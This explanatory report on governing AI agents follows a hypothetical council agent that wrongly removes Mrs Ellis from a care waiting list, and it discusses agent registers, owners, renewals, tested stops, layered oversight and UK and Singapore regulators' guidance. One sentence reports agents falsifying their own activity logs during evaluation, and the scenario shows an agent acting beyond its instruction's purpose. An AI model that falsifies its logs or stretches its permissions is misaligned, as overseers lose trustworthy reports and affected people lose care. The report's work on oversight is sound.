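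An appeals officer could make the same mistake in the other direction. If the system marks the form as verified, meaning that nobody has changed it since February, she may think this confirms that Mrs Ellis is independent. A label such as "unchanged since 3 February; not checked against the recording" would be longer but much safer.

The objection is weaker when the reviewer has a specific question. With linked records, the officer could look up which agent closed the waiting-list entry, on whose instruction, and whether the panel had decided it, without reading thousands of log entries. She might never find out otherwise. The records can't settle whether Mrs Ellis can wash and dress without help. At best, the officer can use them to find the audio if the council has kept it, or to learn early on that it no longer exists and that she should telephone the daughter.

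## Organisational practice: owners, review dates and corrections

The appeals officer telephones the daughter, learns that the form is wrong and reopens Mrs Ellis's case. She has more trouble with the agent, which is still taking other people off waiting lists, because the manager who wrote its instruction changed jobs in April and nobody took over responsibility for it. If authority over an agent is to outlast the first person who holds it, the organisation has to attach that authority to a post that someone always fills, and the agent has to stop if nobody renews its permission.

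### An instruction without its purpose

The agent still has the manager's instruction but, as Rosenbacke and colleagues point out, not the purpose behind it. Suppose the manager wrote "close anything still open" in January because refused requests were cluttering the finance system, the only system the agent could reach at the time. In February the IT team connects the agent to the waiting lists. The unchanged instruction now covers far more than the manager meant. A clerk would at least remember that the instruction was meant for the finance system.

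Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a register of running agents. Each entry has a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's words, only the permissions needed for that purpose, and an end date. The last three rows of this invented entry are additions to their proposal, based on the Ellis case.

| Item | Entry for the council's agent |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of adult care, currently Priya Nair |
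| Purpose | Tell people about refusals and release the money set aside for their care |
| Powers | Send letters and close finance requests |
| End date | 30 June |
| Deputy | Head of care finance |
| How to stop it | The duty IT officer cancels its credential, at any hour |
| Reasons for an early review | A new model, a new connection, a change of owner, a successful appeal |

An IT officer who read the purpose before connecting the waiting lists would have had a reason to ask Nair first. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that the monitoring system, never the agent itself, should record the agent's actions. In July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs.

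Rosenbacke and colleagues also cite a survey, which they call rough, in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running and only a fifth had a procedure for shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey and benefits from alarming results. The survey suggests that unapproved agents are a real problem, but the percentages deserve little weight.

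A register also lists only the agents that people declare. The council could check the register against its login system and refuse credentials to any unregistered agent. This would still miss an agent that uses an employee's login, so the council would have to look for unusual activity on employees' accounts too.

### When the owner leaves

The register needs to list each agent's owner by both name and job title. A name shows whom to call, but only until that person leaves. A job title lasts longer, but the post may be vacant or its new holder may never have heard of the agent. Somebody also has to keep the name up to date.

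The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, has a rule for a similar problem. A firm must take all reasonable steps to give an incoming senior manager the information they need, including about any unresolved breaches of FCA rules. The firm may ask the outgoing manager for a handover note.

The council could connect its register to its staff records. When the manager's move in April appears there, the deputy takes over, and the successor has ten working days to accept the agent or let it stop. Without that choice, the successor would own the agent in name only. Before accepting, the successor reads the agent's purpose and a sample of its recent actions.

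### Renewal, and reasons to look again sooner

An end date achieves little if the software renews every permission by default, or if a manager clicks "renew" on forty entries in one afternoon. Legislatures have had the same problem with sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The US Congress attached one to Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001, a power to obtain business records, and extended the power several times before it lapsed in March 2020. Even when renewal has been a formality for years, an expiry date can still give opponents a chance to end a law or permission.

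A fresh decision requires new evidence. The owner could write a sentence on why the council still needs the agent, examine twenty recent actions that a colleague has picked, and remove any permission the agent hasn't used. Spreading renewals over the year would leave time for this.

If the owner does nothing, the agent should normally stop. But some agents do work that people depend on, such as reminding home carers which clients need medication that day. For these, the register should list who takes over the work by hand, and the owner should get a warning well before the agent is due to stop.

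Some events should bring the review forward, such as a supplier replacing the model, a court changing the law, or complaints showing the same error several times. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare such rules to those of stock exchanges, which decide in advance how far prices must fall before trading stops, so that nobody has to settle it during a panic. The council might decide in advance to suspend the tool after three confirmed errors of the same kind within a month.

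Suspending the tool protects only future clients. If a faulty version has been filling in forms since February, the council also has to reopen the refusals that relied on those forms, and the owner should have the authority to do both.

### What an owner should be able to show

Rosenbacke and colleagues want organisations to write a decision record before they act. It lists who provided the evidence, who objected in advance and what their objections were, and who made the decision. It also includes whether anyone could still stop or reverse the decision, and the organisation later adds the outcome. Such a record would cover the council's decision in January to let the agent run, which a record of a single letter or form would not.

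The challenge has to come from someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the decision going through. Rosenbacke and colleagues would let an independent supervisor read everything but give the public a summary without the challengers' names, so that junior staff can object without being punished later. If the council had asked an occupational therapist to challenge the plan, the phrase "anything still open" might have been dropped at the meeting.

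They also propose a test for answers to questions such as "Who can stop this?" An answer must name a decision owner, give a date and a number that someone else can measure, and either describe a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation or admit that nobody has done either. "We have robust governance with a human in the loop" fails because it does none of these things. The council could pass by replying that Priya Nair has been responsible since 12 January, that staff challenged nine of the agent's planned uses and she changed four, and that nobody has yet tested the stop.

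A low count of stops could mean that the agent works well or that nobody dares to interrupt it. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore prefer to count the decisions that changed after a challenge. But a manager could inflate that number by inviting trivial objections and accepting them all.

They wrote mainly about the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, but they also want hospitals, banks and ministries to keep similar records. Three of them work on tools for this kind of decision review. They support their case mainly with a list of fifty older mechanisms, from football referees to product recalls, which they describe as principles and not proof. The list shows that many institutions have found such arrangements useful, but not how well a register or decision record would work for agents.

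### A stop that someone has tried

An unrehearsed response can go badly, as it did at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. That server still contained a function the firm had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reactivated it. The server sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million.

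Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made the problem worse. The software was not AI, but the firm lacked what an agent's owner also needs: a way to retire old functions, a person who must respond to warnings, and a practised way to stop.

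A council could use dummy cases to test its procedure for stopping an agent. An observer from another department notes when the duty officer cancels the credential and when the agent's last action takes effect. If the agent closes an entry every 90 seconds and takes 12 minutes to stop, it will close eight more entries, which someone must then restore. The observer should also check whether letters remain in the print queue and whether any helper agent is still running. The council should run the test at least once outside office hours, when the people who know the system best are off duty.

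Even if a drill shows that the stop works, people may not use it in time. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of the Swiss financial supervisor, which voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never used the strongest one before the bank collapsed in 2023. An owner may hesitate for similar reasons if stopping the agent means admitting that hundreds of letters were wrong.

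### How findings pass between layers

The owner is often the last to notice a fault that front-line staff correct every week. Gaube and colleagues address this by separating the task layer, where people and an AI system do the work, from three layers of oversight around it. Their example is a hospital that uses an AI tool to check brain scans for bleeding.

| Layer | What someone notices | What they do | What they pass on |
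|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The tool marks a scan as clear | A radiologist reads the scan with the tool's help | The scan and the tool's score |
| Real-time oversight | The tool has missed a bleed | The radiologist overrides the result | A report of the miss |
| Systemic oversight | Similar misses in one group of patients | A governance committee limits the tool's use | A notice to radiologists and the supplier |
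| Compliance oversight | Patient reports suggest that the hospital is failing in its duties | A compliance officer requires retraining | A formal demand to those who maintain the tool |

The layers are roles, so one radiologist can both use the tool and oversee it. An overseer who cannot deal with a risk reports it to another layer, and the response has to reach the people doing the work. If the committee limits the tool but the night shift is never told, the misses continue.

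The council needs more than one layer of oversight. If its note-taking tool drops an important condition from one form in 20, a social worker who completes four forms a week will see the error about once every five weeks, correct it and probably forget it. At that rate, an auditor who compares 59 randomly chosen forms with their recordings has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one such error, because 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95. An auditor who spots only half of the errors needs to check 119 forms for the same chance of finding one. The auditor also has to compare the forms with the recordings before the council deletes the audio.

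Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework by filling in a template for four uses of AI, including hiring and automated insulin delivery. The hiring case exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave a problem to the other. The exercise took place on paper, so it shows that the template can reveal gaps but not that organisations using it catch more errors.

To avoid that gap, each flag could carry a reference number, the name of one person who must reply, and a deadline. The council could then measure the time from the first sign of trouble to a proper assessment. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend recording this interval, which was about two months in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

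### What financial supervisors saw and what they recommend

Banks and insurers have regulators who can inspect their controls, so their experience is a useful check on these proposals. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, draws on supervision, contact with industry and the regulator's AI testing programmes. The publication contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026).

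This table lists the practices the FCA observed separately from the advice it gave. The observations come mostly from the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, and the advice also draws on Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026).

| Subject | What the FCA saw at some firms | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | They introduced AI tools before settling who was responsible, and had no clear route for raising or challenging problems | Senior managers own the risks from the design stage |
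| Approval | They lacked a formal process to test, challenge and approve uses of AI, which left gaps in their documents | Compliance, risk and audit staff have the skill and authority to intervene |
| Suppliers | They accepted suppliers' assurances without testing them | Contracts give firms notice of changes to a model |
| Dependence | One firm had to redesign its product when its model went out of service | Firms plan a fallback and an exit |

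The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) adds that some firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Among the better examples, one firm had an independent ethics panel review proposed uses before deployment, and another kept a live list of signs that a customer using a chatbot might need a human adviser.

The FCA's findings support assigning owners early, since firms that did so later had gaps. But its examples are illustrative, so they cannot show how common each failing is. They also don't show that firms with clear owners had fewer bad outcomes.

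The FCA mostly makes recommendations about agents rather than setting requirements. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of agents and warns that adding human review can create false comfort. If a firm relies on a person to catch a model's errors, the FCA wants the firm to consider changing the model or how it uses the model.

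Firms have started to deploy agents, but few appear to let them act alone. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes an October survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. Of the 105 firms that responded, 80 per cent had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. The survey did not cover the whole sector.

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) followed in November. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* explains that a firm and its senior managers remain responsible for an agent even if another company supplied it. They must understand how much autonomy the agent has and how to control it, including under stress. Firms should also prepare for customers' own agents by working out how to recognise an agent and establish what its owner has allowed it to do. The FCA has promised a fuller framework for agents'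 identity and authority but has not yet published it.

Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance* (2026) describes Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime, a framework that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and financial companies published in July. Fintech News Singapore reports that the framework sets out how a firm can authorise an agent's action, send it to a person for review and record the decision, all before the agent carries it out. It covers, for example, agents that start payments or approve credit.

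This is a proposal from the regulator and the industry, not a report on how well such safeguards have worked. An older MAS paper, from December 2024, gives observations from a review of selected banks. It described inventories of AI as good practice, but dealt with AI models in general and came before banks used many agents.

### Correcting a record that others have copied

Even when an owner acts at once, an error may already have spread to other records. By December the word "independent" could have reached the panel's minutes, the housing department, and a hospital that planned Mrs Ellis's discharge after a fall, and correcting the form would not change those copies.

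Article 19 of the GDPR deals with part of this problem. When an organisation corrects personal data, it must tell each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the person concerned asks, it must also name the recipients. The article does not require a recipient to reconsider a decision that relied on the error, so Mrs Ellis could still be at home without help after the hospital corrected the word in its file.

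In science, corrections can spread poorly even when anyone can look them up. Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider, in *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (2021), examined 13,252 passages that cited biomedical papers after their retraction. Only 722 (5.4 per cent) acknowledged the retraction. Schneider and colleagues (2020) traced citations of one clinical trial that a journal retracted in 2008 because of falsified data. Researchers were still citing it as sound evidence 11 years later. Some later papers may have repeated its claims from other articles without citing the trial at all.

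Telling people directly about a problem in their work often doesn't get it corrected. In *A Randomized Trial Alerting Authors* (2022), Alison Avenell and colleagues studied 88 medical reviews and guidelines that cited retracted trials. They judged that removing the trials would probably change the findings of 45. They emailed the authors up to three times, in some cases copying in the journal's editor. About half replied, but a year later only nine of the publications had carried a notice about the problem. Copying in the editor did not produce more replies.

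The council can list most of the organisations that received the form, whereas a journal cannot know who has read a paper. A false statement about one person's care is also easier to correct than a medical guideline. But a retracted paper has a title and a public notice that readers can find, and a single word in a care file has neither. The low rate of repair in Avenell's trial is therefore a reason for councils to check the result, though it does not predict how often their own corrections will succeed.

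| Step | In the Ellis case | The step is complete when |
|---|---|---|
| Find the recipients | Search the access logs and sent messages, and ask the agent's supplier for any stored notes | The owner has a list, including doubtful cases |
| Notify them | Send the old wording, the new wording and the reason | A named person at each organisation has replied |
| Reopen dependent decisions | Ask the hospital whether it relied on the word when it planned her discharge | Someone with authority has decided again |
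| Confirm the repair | Look at the files again after a month | The correction is still there and Mrs Ellis has the help she is due |

The last step is necessary because software can restore an error. A nightly import from an old database may overwrite the corrected field, or a language model summarising the whole file may repeat "independent" from the original form. The council should keep that form, because Mrs Ellis might need it as evidence, but mark it as superseded and exclude it from the material that AI tools use for new summaries.

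If the tool caused the fault, other people's files may contain it too. The council could first check the files of people it refused, because they are the most likely to be going without help, and check favourable decisions later.

### Who pays for the extra care

If the council runs 60 agents, renews each one twice a year and spends two hours on every renewal, the reviews take 240 hours a year, or more than six working weeks. The council can probably spare that time. Checking every action costs much more. Wei You Pan's Business Times article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, while the language model accounted for 20 to 25 per cent.

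Pan works for the database company MongoDB, and one agent is weak evidence about others. Still, he sensibly concludes that banks should concentrate human review on actions that greatly affect customers, have a high value or are hard to reverse. He also accepts that a checkpoint may be worth keeping for accountability even if it rarely changes anything. For the council, closing a duplicate finance request could go ahead without a person, while removing someone from a waiting list could wait until the next morning. The delay would slow hundreds of correct closures to prevent a few wrong ones.

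The records also expose staff. Managers could use logs of who challenged what, and how quickly each person responded to a flag, to find a weak point in the process or to single out a troublesome colleague. The council can reduce this risk by reporting figures for each agent instead of each employee and by restricting access to challengers' names. Staff will reasonably doubt these limits unless they have a say in setting them.

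Blame is the hardest drawback to control, since a named owner is an obvious candidate for what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge the owner on the process, not the outcome. The owner could use the record to defend a reasonable decision that turned out badly, but would have no defence for ignoring a warning without a written reason. They admit that this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because people under too much personal pressure choose whatever is easiest to defend.

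Surgery provides evidence of this. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove and colleagues found that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgeons and hospitals, providers shifted operations towards healthier patients, and sicker patients did worse. An agent's owner might similarly refuse every useful but risky application, or send so many cases for human review that nobody has time to read them. Nair should therefore be able to decline an agent she cannot supervise, and the council should record who overruled her if it goes ahead anyway.
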